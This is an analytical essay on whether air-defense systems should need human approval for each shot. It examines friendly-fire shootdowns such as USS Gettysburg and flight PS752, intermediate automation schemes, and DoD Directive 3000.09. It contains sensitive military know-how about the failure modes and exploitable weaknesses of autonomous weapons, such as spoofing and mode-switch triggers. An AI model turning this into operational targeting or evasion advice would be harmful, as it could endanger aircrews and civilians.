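The best argument for requiring approval is that people can use information the radar doesn't provide. An officer who knows that jets are due back from a strike at 2 a.m. has reason to doubt that an object reported as a missile on their route home at that time really is one. People can also telephone an air traffic controller, ask a pilot to answer by radio, or remember that the software made the same mistake last week.

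Approval also limits the damage one fault can do. Suppose a software update causes 40 batteries to classify aircraft making a common type of descent as missiles. In automatic mode, each battery would fire at the next aircraft that descended that way, and several might do so before anybody found the cause. If a person has to approve each shot, a battery fires only if its own crew accepts the error, and the other crews can be warned after the first mistake.

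The U.S. Navy has had a fault of this kind. After one of its cruisers shot down an American jet, a Navy officer told reporters that a problem with how IFF worked with the ship's other systems was "across the board", not just on that ship. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the officer as adding that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. If every ship had let software with that fault fire by itself, the result could have been disastrous. If crews on the other ships often recognized friendly jets despite the fault, that would be strong evidence for human approval, but the published accounts give no count of such cases.

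### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser was the USS Gettysburg, which ran air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Early on December 22, 2024, it fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. Marine Corps Times, summarizing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

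The ship's captain decided to fire. The attack that night was fairly light. An official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the carrier's group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, with reports of more drones in the air. The group had been defending itself for several hours, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. Those hours might have tired the crew, but the missiles and drones arrived far too slowly for the crew to run out of time to order shots. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators concluded people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

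The crew lacked much of the knowledge that makes human approval valuable. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that night's strike on Yemen. Its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The plan also changed during the night because the Houthis responded sooner than expected and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships.

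The ship's equipment was also unreliable. Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system was failing intermittently. A helicopter landing forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had a radar fault. A new watch team took over while the jets were returning and, according to The Washington Times (2025), did not know about the IFF fault. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. When the jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", the crew took them for cruise missiles.

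The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the IFF and radar faults. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and similar ships use.

In 2003, Patriot's software had supplied the wrong label, but on the Gettysburg the screens showed "unknown" and people decided that the jets were missiles. The multiplication above leaves out human errors like this because it counts only the bad targets that software proposes. The published accounts don't give the settings that would determine whether automatic mode would have spared the jets, such as whether the computer could have fired at unknown tracks.

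### How one fault can disable two safeguards

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives the fullest explanation of the missing data in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so his details are less certain than the investigators'.

According to Eyer, Aegis has an automatic safeguard against friendly fire. Before every shot, it sends the target a Mode 5 query, the encrypted military IFF signal, and it will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. But the software that handled these replies sometimes delayed them, along with the position reports that jets send over Link 16 and messages from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. If a reply never arrives, the safeguard cannot distinguish a friendly jet from a missile. The missing messages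 also deprived the crew of evidence, so one fault could weaken both the automatic check and the human one.

The official findings support part of this. TWZ quotes investigators describing outdated IFF displays and IFF data that did not match the network ships use to share radar tracks.

Eyer also writes that several people had correctly identified the jet. One operator had received a valid IFF reply from it before the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labeled it a missile. A second operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the software. Somebody on the carrier said over the air-defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

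If Eyer is right, the ship had independent information that did not reach the captain. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Adding another person doesn't help if that person notices the error but mentions it only once.

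The carrier group's commanders could also have ordered the Gettysburg to stop. At about the time of the first shot, a lawyer on their staff noticed that a supposed missile was showing as a friendly track. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the officer supervising the battle took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The Gettysburg needed about one minute to fire its second missile, so the order came too late to prevent that shot.

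The second missile missed, but accounts differ on how. The Washington Times reports that it deactivated before impact, which might mean that somebody aborted it. The jet's crew said the missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water. If somebody did abort it, human control saved the two crew members.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

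On January 8, 2020, Iran's air defenses were on high alert because Iran had just fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and expected retaliation. A Revolutionary Guards missile unit shot down flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Janes identifies the weapon as a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle.

*PS752 Accident Investigation* (Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2020), Iran's factual report, states that the crew had moved the vehicle and then failed to realign it with north. This rotated every bearing on its display by 107 degrees, or 105 according to Iran's later final report. The airliner was southeast of the unit, at a bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator saw it at 250 degrees, in the west-southwest. An airliner that had just taken off therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the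 direction of Iraq.

The operator fired a missile 45 seconds after detecting the airliner. At 25 seconds he tried to report it to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. In the next 20 seconds he examined the information on his display, judged the target to be a threat and fired. He launched a second missile 30 seconds after the first because the target was still on his screen. Iran says these times are accurate to within three seconds.

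Iran's rules did not allow an operator to fire without an order, even if he could not reach the center. The report calls this another "error prevention layer", and it should have worked well. An air-defense coordination center had cleared flight 752 for departure about 20 minutes before the operator's call. If he was trying to reach the same center, staff there could have told him that an airliner had just left. But *Command and Control Failures*, part of a Canadian government analysis, notes that Iran never explained where the missile unit fitted into its command structure, or whether the unit received data on civilian flights.

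The rule failed because the operator could break it. A launcher that required an electronic code from the center would have stopped him, but a safeguard that can stop every unauthorized shot will also stop some shots at real missiles. An enemy could have disarmed the unit by jamming its communications, leaving it in a similar position to some Ukrainian units in 2022, which waited for radio calls that never came.

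This account comes mostly from the Iranian government, whose forces fired, so it needs checking. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls Iran's scenario plausible but says that Iran provided no evidence for it. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a separate team, draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. The team found the available information consistent with a misaligned radar and knew of nothing that contradicted the claim that the operator fired without approval. But they rejected the idea that he alone was to blame. Nobody had corrected the alignment in the six hours the unit had been operating, and the authorities had placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport without closing the airspace.

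The false bearing explains only part of the error. Rotating the display changes an aircraft's apparent position and direction, but not its speed, its height or the strength of its radar echo. The Canadian team wrote in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that a properly used Tor in good condition should let its operator tell a large airliner from a cruise missile. The operator therefore had some evidence that the false bearing did not affect, and either did not use it or misread it.

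The operator probably also had a chance to change his mind after firing. According to *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the first missile exploded about 18 seconds after launch, and experts consulted for the analysis said an operator could probably stop a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance.

### Kuwait in 2026, and two cases with little public evidence

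On the morning of March 2, 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three with three missiles. According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), the newspaper relied on three people familiar with initial reports. TWZ could not confirm the story but found it plausible, because the visible damage and the crews' survival suggested small missiles fired from behind rather than heavy ground-launched ones. The official wording doesn't rule this out, since fighters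 are part of a country's air defenses.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that more than six months after three US F-15Es were destroyed, the public still had no full explanation of how they were misidentified. By then, Congressional Research Service figures listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses.

If the newspaper is right, this is not a case of manual reversion, because a fighter pilot has no automatic mode to switch off. But it challenges the idea that a pause between shots stops an error from spreading. One person apparently made the same mistake three times, and the Gettysburg's captain and the Iranian operator each made theirs twice. People don't necessarily reconsider between shots, and they may take a target that keeps flying as proof that they need to fire again. Still, each error was confined to one firing ship, vehicle or aircraft,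 whereas a software fault could affect every unit that runs the program.

| Case | Who decided | Time taken | Data | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Gettysburg | The ship's captain | Not given, but enough according to investigators | Unreliable IFF and data link, jets shown as unknown | Two cruise missiles and at least two drones |
| Flight 752 | One operator, without the required order | 45 seconds | Bearings wrong by 107 degrees, no contact with the center | None in progress, but Iran expected one |
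| Kuwait | Reportedly one fighter pilot | Not public | Not public | Aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones |

Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 came under fire near Grozny in southern Russia on December 25, 2024, during a Ukrainian drone attack, and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian air-defense missiles had exploded near the airliner, and mentioned technical failures in the air-defense system. He did not say who ordered the shots, how long they had to decide, or whether the system was in automatic mode, so the crash could be evidence for or against human approval.

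Another case is too recent to judge. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman on December 4, 2026, after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary statement quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). Iran had just launched drones and missiles toward ships and American forces in the area.

### Why people and machines fail together

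In the two cases with published findings, the people who fired were not overwhelmed by attackers. The Gettysburg's crew faced a few threats over several hours, and the Iranian operator faced none. Both were relying on equipment they did not know was faulty.

Such a fault can greatly affect a decision. Suppose ten tracks are approaching a ship, eight of them friendly jets and two missiles. If the ship's IFF works and gets replies from 95 percent of friendly jets, an average of 0.4 jets and both missiles will stay silent. A silent track then has about an 83 percent chance of being a missile. If the IFF has failed, all ten tracks are silent, and each has only a 20 percent chance of being a missile. A crew that doesn't know about the failure will still put the chance at 83 percent, as will software that relies on the same replies.

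An alert crew might notice that no aircraft are replying and suspect the equipment. An intermittent fault like the Gettysburg's is harder to spot because some aircraft still reply.

Human approval prevents many fewer mistaken shots when the same faults mislead both the software and the crew. In the earlier example, the crew wrongly approved one bad target in ten, which cut the risk to each friendly aircraft from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Suppose instead that half of the software's errors come from IFF failures that also mislead the crew, so that it approves nine in ten of those and one in ten of the rest. The crew then approves half of all the errors, and the risk falls only to one in 2,000.

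An operator's knowledge of the wider situation doesn't always correct bad data, and may reinforce the error. The Gettysburg's crew thought that every friendly jet had landed, so an enemy missile seemed the obvious explanation for anything approaching. The Iranian operator knew that his country expected retaliation, and the false bearing placed the target in the direction from which he would have expected an attack. An officer who knows the real flight plan can correct a bad label, but one who is mistaken about the plan may trust the label more.

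People who see a computer's label before judging for themselves also tend to accept its mistakes, so a person's approval of a labeled target may add even less protection against mistaken shots than one would expect from the shared data alone.

Telling crews about equipment faults would help and take little effort. A person who knows that the IFF is unreliable can stop treating a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile, whereas software will keep doing so unless its designers included a way to detect the fault. TWZ reports that information about the failures on the Gettysburg was not properly passed up the chain of command. A short list of broken equipment at each change of watch might have prevented the shootdown without slowing any engagement.

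Requiring approval can also create hazards. In 2003, for example, because launchers were kept on standby, an order to prepare them had the effect of an order to fire. Waiting for approval also gives real missiles more time to get through. And a crew with the authority to fire can choose targets that the software would not have fired at, as the crew of the Gettysburg may have done.

### The shots that nobody fired

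All of these cases come from lists of accidents, which leave out the occasions when people got it right. The number that matters for human approval is:

share of bad targets rejected = shots rightly withheld / (shots rightly withheld + mistaken shots)

Investigators' reports on mistaken shots can't show how often human approval prevents them, because they leave out the bad targets that crews rejected. If crews fired four mistaken shots in ten years, investigators would write the same four reports whether the crews had also rejected four bad targets, catching half of the errors, or 396, catching 99 percent.

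Withheld shots can easily go unreported, as the night of the Gettysburg shootdown shows. The ship targeted three jets and held its fire on the third, but Task & Purpose points out that Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet it hit. The public learned about the third jet because the Navy was investigating the loss of the first. If the ship had held its fire on all three, there would probably have been no public report.

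Flight 752 raises the same problem, because the public record doesn't show how many airliners the operator judged correctly. Four others left Tehran safely immediately before it, according to the Government of Canada. He was right four times out of five if he saw them all on his misaligned display and recognized them as harmless, but he may have seen none of them and misjudged the only airliner he had to assess. Even one mistake in five would be a terrible rate beside an international airport.

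Comparing the safety of manual and automatic fire requires the rate of mistaken shots per friendly flight, not just the number of mistaken shots from each. Suppose crews working manually watch a million friendly flights and shoot down four, while systems in automatic mode watch 10,000 and shoot down one. People would account for four of the five losses, but automatic mode would be 25 times as dangerous per flight.

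Better evidence would come from running the automatic firing logic in the background while people keep the authority to fire. For each track, the system would record whether it would have fired, what the crew did, how many seconds remained and which information the crew had. Flight records could later establish which targets were friendly. The crew's contribution would then be:

friendly aircraft saved by approval = shots the software alone would have fired − shots the crew alone fired

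If the software would have fired at 20 friendly aircraft that the crew spared, and the crew fired at one that the software would have spared, human approval prevented a net 19 mistaken shots. The same records would also show how often crews held fire against real missiles, which the comparison must include.

A study of how reliably crews reject bad targets would need many such targets, because a short run of correct rejections proves little. If a crew wrongly approves 1 percent of bad targets, it has about a 5 percent chance of rejecting 300 in a row. A record of 300 straight correct rejections would therefore support a claim that the error rate is below about 1 percent. But if all 300 came from quiet days, they would be weak evidence of how a crew performs after hours under attack.

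Simulator experiments could fill part of that gap. Researchers could put many crews through a night like the Gettysburg's, telling some that the IFF had failed and leaving others to find out. They could also vary whether someone with better information could reach the captain. This would show how much each change reduced mistaken shots, though crews in a simulator don't fear being hit by a real missile.

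### When a person can really check a target

Human approval is most likely to prevent a mistaken shot when traffic is light, time is ample and the crew can get information from outside its own system. The USS Coontz met all three conditions in 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft approached. The crew asked the pilot to identify the aircraft while preparing weapons in case it attacked, and the pilot answered while there was still time to defend the ship.

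A crew has to meet all three conditions within the same available time. If it needs 30 seconds to ask someone outside and get an answer, and another 15 to decide, it can properly check one target every 45 seconds, working through them one after another.

| Threat that the target appears to be | Time available | Shots approved at 20 seconds each | Targets properly checked at 45 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
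| Missile at 900 m/s | 23 s | 1 | 0 |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 73 s | 3 | 1 |
| Drone at 50 m/s | 450 s | 22 | 10 |

If three tracks that look like the slower missile arrive together, a crew has time to approve all three shots but can properly check at most one. For the others, it can only accept or reject what the screen shows. Human approval is then mostly nominal, but it still delays the defense's response.

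Extra time doesn't help if the crew can't reach anyone to ask, or doesn't know that it needs to ask. The Gettysburg's crew had enough time, according to the investigators, but did not know that the ship's IFF had failed. The Iranian operator tried to reach the coordination center and fired when he got no answer. No missile was on its way, so waiting for a reply would have done no harm, but he had no way to know that.

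## What lies between fully automatic and fully manual

A crew that has time to check only one of three incoming tracks properly could pick the most doubtful one and leave the other two to the computer. Patriot crews had little chance to divide the work this way. Hawley thought the system's major problem was that its automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". He noted that most automated systems leave some functions to people.

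Hawley also warned of a "dangerous middle ground" between full automation and manual control. The automation is not reliable enough to run alone, but people who mostly watch it are bad at stepping in when it fails. Partial automation therefore helps only if it leaves people a job they can do.

As a rough comparison, in the earlier example of a 20-missile raid, two operators had time to order only eight engagements in 60 seconds, so an average of 13.6 missiles got through, compared with four in automatic mode.

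### Automatic fire against some threats only

The U.S. Army already divides the work by type of target, with the computer engaging ballistic missiles and people approving shots at aircraft and cruise missiles. Suppose 12 of the 20 missiles are ballistic and eight are cruise missiles. The computer engages the 12, the crew has just enough time to engage the eight, and an average of four get through, the same as in automatic mode. If all 20 are cruise missiles, the crew can still engage only eight.

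The weakness is that the software's classification of a target determines whether a person checks it. An operator has a chance to notice if the software misclassifies a friendly jet as a cruise missile, but if it misclassifies the jet as a ballistic missile, the system can fire without an operator's approval. A false missile track near a jet is also dangerous, and according to Hawley, one led to the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003.

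Designers could reduce this risk by basing permission to fire automatically on an object's measurements instead of how the system classifies it. Friendly aircraft do not fly at a height of 40 km, so the system could fire automatically only at objects that the radar had tracked above that height. This would protect a jet whose descent resembles a missile's. It might not prevent the system from firing at a false track caused by interference, because the measured height could be false too.

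### Automatic fire in some places or at some hours

A commander can close a block of airspace to friendly aircraft and allow automatic fire inside it, perhaps over the sea at night. People then make the important decision hours earlier, when they have time to call air traffic controllers and squadrons. If half of a 20-missile raid comes through the automatic sector, the computer engages those ten missiles and the crew engages eight of the other ten, so an average of 5.6 get through. If the whole raid comes from another direction, the crew still engages only eight, and an average of 13.6 get through.

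This arrangement fails when the flight plan is wrong or out of date. The crew of the Gettysburg believed that all friendly jets had landed. If they had therefore opened an automatic sector, the returning jets would have flown into it. The arrangement also fails when the equipment's bearings are wrong. The bearings of the missile unit that shot down flight 752 were off by 107 degrees. If it had been allowed to fire automatically only toward the west, it would still have placed the airliner, which was to the southeast, inside that sector.

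An interlock that blocks fire near a friendly transponder, like the Coyote's at Al Tanf, can protect aircraft that stray from the plan, but not aircraft whose transponders have failed.

### Automatic fire above a set load

The system could switch to automatic mode when it counts more than a set number of hostile tracks, say eight. The crew would keep control on almost every day of the year, and the computer would take over only in a raid too large for them to handle. If the software needs 20 seconds to confirm that the tracks are real, it still has 40 of the 60 seconds left to fire. Against fast, low missiles that leave 23 seconds, it would have only three seconds to fire.

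The software's mistakes can also trigger the switch to automatic. Suppose six missiles are coming, which the crew could handle manually, but the software has mislabeled three returning jets as missiles. It counts nine hostile tracks, switches to automatic and fires at all of them, so the crew loses the chance to recognize the jets.

The switch also comes when the crew is busiest and most likely to miss it. Asking the crew to accept the switch first helped Army aviators in an experiment on adaptive automation, but a crew facing fast missiles may not have the seconds needed to respond.

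If the system switches modes at eight tracks, it could flip back and forth when the number hovers around eight. Thermostats avoid the same problem by using two thresholds. An air defense could go automatic above ten tracks and return to manual only below five. This is steadier, but it keeps automatic fire on as the raid thins out, when friendly fighters may be flying home.

### A veto with a time limit

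With a timed veto, the computer announces each target and fires at the end of a countdown unless somebody stops it. It engages all 20 missiles, so about four get through. How much the veto protects friendly aircraft depends on how many targets people can examine in time:

targets examined = operators × countdown / time to examine one target

If two operators each need 15 seconds per target, a 45-second countdown gives them time to examine six targets, while a five-second countdown is too short to examine even one. With the longer countdown, they can decide whether to veto every engagement in a raid of five, but only six in a raid of 20. One advantage over a load trigger is that control passes to the computer gradually, without a change of mode that the crew could miss.

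The order of the checks matters too. If one of 20 tracks is a friendly jet and the operators pick six at random, they have a 30 percent chance of examining it. Software that showed them the tracks with the least certain labels first could make that much more likely, but not if it had given the jet a wrong label with a high confidence score.

When a weapon lets operators abort an interceptor in flight, they have more time to examine targets. If the interceptors fly for another 30 seconds, the two operators can examine ten targets instead of six, though each abort wastes an interceptor. Aborting also requires people to act quickly, and on the Gettysburg the order to cease fire took almost five minutes.

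If the operator doesn't respond, a system that needs approval holds its fire, but one that gives the operator only a veto shoots. The Stark's Phalanx operator was away when the missiles arrived, so a veto would have suited that ship better, provided the gun was switched on and could point at them. Beside a busy airport, a system with the same rule could shoot down an airliner because its operator was slow to object.

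### Approving a raid as a group

One officer can also decide that a group of tracks is an attack and authorize the computer to engage all of them. If the decision takes 20 seconds, the computer has 40 seconds left to engage all 20 missiles. The decision is also easier than judging each track separately, because it may be obvious that 20 objects arriving together from enemy territory are a raid, even when nobody could be sure about any one of them.

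But a single approval for a group of 20 tracks also covers any mistakes in the group. If each track independently has a 99 percent chance of being hostile, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is not (1 − 0.99²⁰). It could be a friendly fighter chasing the missiles.

The approval also needs a defined scope. If it covers a fixed list of tracks, a missile that appears ten seconds later needs a new decision, and so might one that the radar loses and finds again. If it covers everything in an area for the next two minutes, it also covers a friendly jet that flies into that area.

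| Arrangement | Expected leakers in the raid of 20 | What exposes a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic against ballistic missiles only, 12 of the 20 | 4 | The wrong label |
| Automatic in one sector, with half the raid | 5.6 | Flying outside the plan |
| Automatic above eight tracks | 4 | Mislabeled tracks that set off the trigger |
| Veto with a 45-second countdown | 4 | Nobody examining it in time |
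| Approval of the whole raid | 4 | Flying close to the missiles |

In this example, every arrangement stops nearly as many missiles as automatic mode, so the choice depends mostly on which mistake is least likely at a given site. Commanders can also combine arrangements, but a second safeguard adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first. For example, a closed sector and approval of a whole raid may both depend on the same flight plan.

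### What an opponent could gain

An opponent can benefit from a defense's mistakes even if none of its missiles get through. A false engagement can kill aircrew and turn allies against the defender. It may also lead commanders to switch off automatic fire, which helps the opponent if a mass attack follows. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, notes that Pentagon policy lists spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

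Commanders who always switch to manual control after a mistaken shot are predictable. If they have time to investigate, they would do better to find out what caused the error and restrict only the affected part of the system.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

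The directive waives the senior review for "operator-supervised" weapons, including air defenses, that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. They must still go through ordinary approval and realistic testing, and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The exemption covers developing and fielding weapons, so it doesn't determine which mode a commander should use at a given time. The directive also doesn't define "appropriate" or specify how many missiles make an attack a saturation attack. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that people can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but the operators may not have enough time to do so in every raid.

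The glossary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, distinguishes between two of the intermediate arrangements. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects a particular flight of enemy aircraft and the weapon engages only that group. Permission to engage a general class of target, such as one model of aircraft, does not count as selecting a group. Approving fire on a particular raid can therefore be semi-autonomous, while automatic fire by threat type is autonomous, even though both let four missiles through in the example.

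The glossary also accounts for the harm that holding fire can cause. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

In an earlier version of the directive, the exemption covered fixed defenses of crewed bases and weapons on board crewed vehicles and ships. The 2023 text added the defense of uncrewed vehicles and networked defenses, in which the weapon can be away from what it protects. An analyst told Breaking Defense that including uncrewed vehicles made armed robots easier to develop. Including networked defenses matters more for mass attacks, because a distant weapon depends on a network for data on what is flying near the target, and failed data links contributed to several of the shootdowns.

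Even officials have misread the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021, a colonel in its counter-drone office said the policy required a person to authorize each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". An article in War on the Rocks points out that the policy does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Some crews may therefore be working manually because somebody misunderstood the rules, a problem that better software would not fix.

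### Changes in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, and its exemption for saturation attacks may soon change.

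Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short timetable. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that the United States could lose the use of bases or airspace in allied countries after a serious incident. An adversary would then have a reason to trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against that danger (Gallego, 2026).

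The directive already lets the deputy secretary of defense speed up the process by waiving the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under a law summarized by AGORA, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for it and how long it will last.

Hegseth has pushed to speed up drone defense. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson saying the Pentagon's counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Under a later memo, dated November 5, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

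This could produce records of the times when caution kept a defense from being used, which militaries rarely count. But Vincent does not mention any requirement to also record the mistaken shots that caution prevented. If officials report only the unused defenses, every refusal will look harmful in the records. The memo also deals mainly with buying, fielding and using counter-drone weapons, so it does not settle whether a person should approve each shot.

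### The dispute over more autonomy

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who led the Pentagon's joint missile defense command, argued in 2025 that future defenses must be able to destroy drones and missiles without a person involved. He expected drone swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defenses. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reports that he wanted the system to identify the threat and then choose the right interceptor or jammer by itself.

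Gainey described a goal that would first require the system to identify threats positively and accurately, which is demanding. He also thought adding sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than relying on automation alone. Ukraine's success against slow drones supports that view.

The Marine Corps' air defense system MADIS combines radar and cameras with a jammer, Stinger missiles and a 30 mm gun. In March 2025, the defense company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make it more autonomous and add a small drone that attacks incoming drones. It is unclear from the public description whether a person must approve each shot.

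Another compromise, for a system with several weapons, is to let the computer jam drones by itself but require approval to fire a missile. Jamming a friendly drone by mistake usually does less harm than shooting down a friendly jet. The directive similarly exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from the senior review. But jamming won't stop a ballistic missile, or a drone that can navigate without radio signals.

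Bode and Watts look at the same trend and think automation has already gone too far. They examined 28 air-defense systems and concluded that automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may have little to do for hours, then have seconds to find an error in a calculation too fast to follow. Bode and Watts do not think better training can fully solve this. They also worry that each new system makes a small human role seem normal, so governments accept it without debating it.

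Gainey and his critics agree that people cannot closely supervise every shot in a very fast attack. Gainey would make the machine good enough to act alone, while Bode and Watts would set legal limits so that operators can always understand and question its choices. In the raid of 20, those limits, applied strictly, would forbid firing at targets nobody had time to examine, so more missiles would get through.

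Writers also disagree about when people should exercise judgment. The War on the Rocks article argues that the phrase "in the loop" falsely suggests continuous supervision, and that the human judgment that matters is the decision to authorize force before a weapon is used. Bode and Watts consider human control at the moment of use decisive. Closing a sector in advance would satisfy the first view but probably not the second.

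The value of a human check at the last moment may depend on the traffic. A commander who has emptied a block of airspace has already made a real decision about everything that later flies into it, and an operator with five seconds could add little. In mixed traffic, the case for the check is much stronger because nobody can know in advance which aircraft will lose its transponder.

Governments are also divided. In September 2025, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The United Kingdom uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" in its policy. Neither phrase specifies how many seconds of review are enough. Hawley saw the same problem with an older American requirement for "positive human control". He wrote that in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

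### What would make trust warranted

Hawley accepts automatic fire as clearly necessary for defending against many ballistic missiles, as long as crews recognize that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. That experience has to include large raids and friendly aircraft at the same time. A test with 20 missiles and no friendly aircraft can't show whether automatic mode would shoot one down, which is the error people fear most. Three missiles are too few to overwhelm a crew, even when friendly aircraft are present.

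Live tests would be too small to measure rare errors. If a system makes no mistakes in n trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. Simulating 200 raids, each with ten friendly aircraft, gives 2,000 trials. If the system made no mistakes in them, its error rate would probably be below about one in 670. In 2003, Patriot wrongly fired at roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. To show that a system's error rate is lower than that, testers would need about 60,000 trials without a mistake.

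Recorded traffic could supply 60,000 flights for testing. At the pace of the 2003 war, about 1,400 sorties a day, recording them would take about six weeks if they all passed within range. Testers could then add simulated raids to the recordings and run the firing software on them. This would not reproduce every fault of real equipment under attack, so some live tests would still be necessary.

The directive requires testing against adversaries who adapt, and further testing after software changes. New ways of moving between operating states may require another operational test of the whole system. A load trigger should count as one of these, because the switch between states may be the riskiest moment.

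The timing of tests also matters. Hawley describes the Pentagon's development process as an "irreversible waterfall", in which the most important evaluation comes when there is little time or money left for redesign. The Army's IBCS, a command system that links radars and launchers, is an example of this risk. In *US Army’s air defense modernization boss on missiles, machine learning* (Judson, 2024), Colonel William Parker acknowledged "some challenges" in its first operational test. The Army had already decided on full-rate production, but the test of whether it had fixed the problems was still months away.

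Governments should also publish error rates separately for each mode. A single success rate does not show how many friendly aircraft the system would have fired at, or how its performance changes when it faces 50 missiles instead of five. Full figures could help an attacker, so a government might publish only broad ranges and share the details with independent testers and with allies whose pilots fly nearby.

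Better identification is the most attractive improvement because it reduces mistaken shots without slowing any engagement. If it halved the chance of a false engagement in both modes of the earlier example, automatic mode would become the better choice when the chance of a raid is above 0.08, instead of 0.16. But engineers have to know what failed. After three American jets went down over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) asked whether the jets had failed to answer an IFF query or the people or equipment querying them had missed the answer. New transponders would fix only the first problem.

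Crews also need practice in changing modes. Hawley criticized Patriot training for relying on "rote drills" and wanted difficult cases that force crews to think. A useful exercise might begin with a quiet sky, add a raid without warning and include one friendly jet that the software has mislabeled. Instructors would record how long the crew took to change modes, whether everyone knew which mode the system was in and whether anybody noticed the mislabeled jet. Crews should also practice the change back to manual, because a system still firing automatically could shoot down friendly aircraft returning after a raid.
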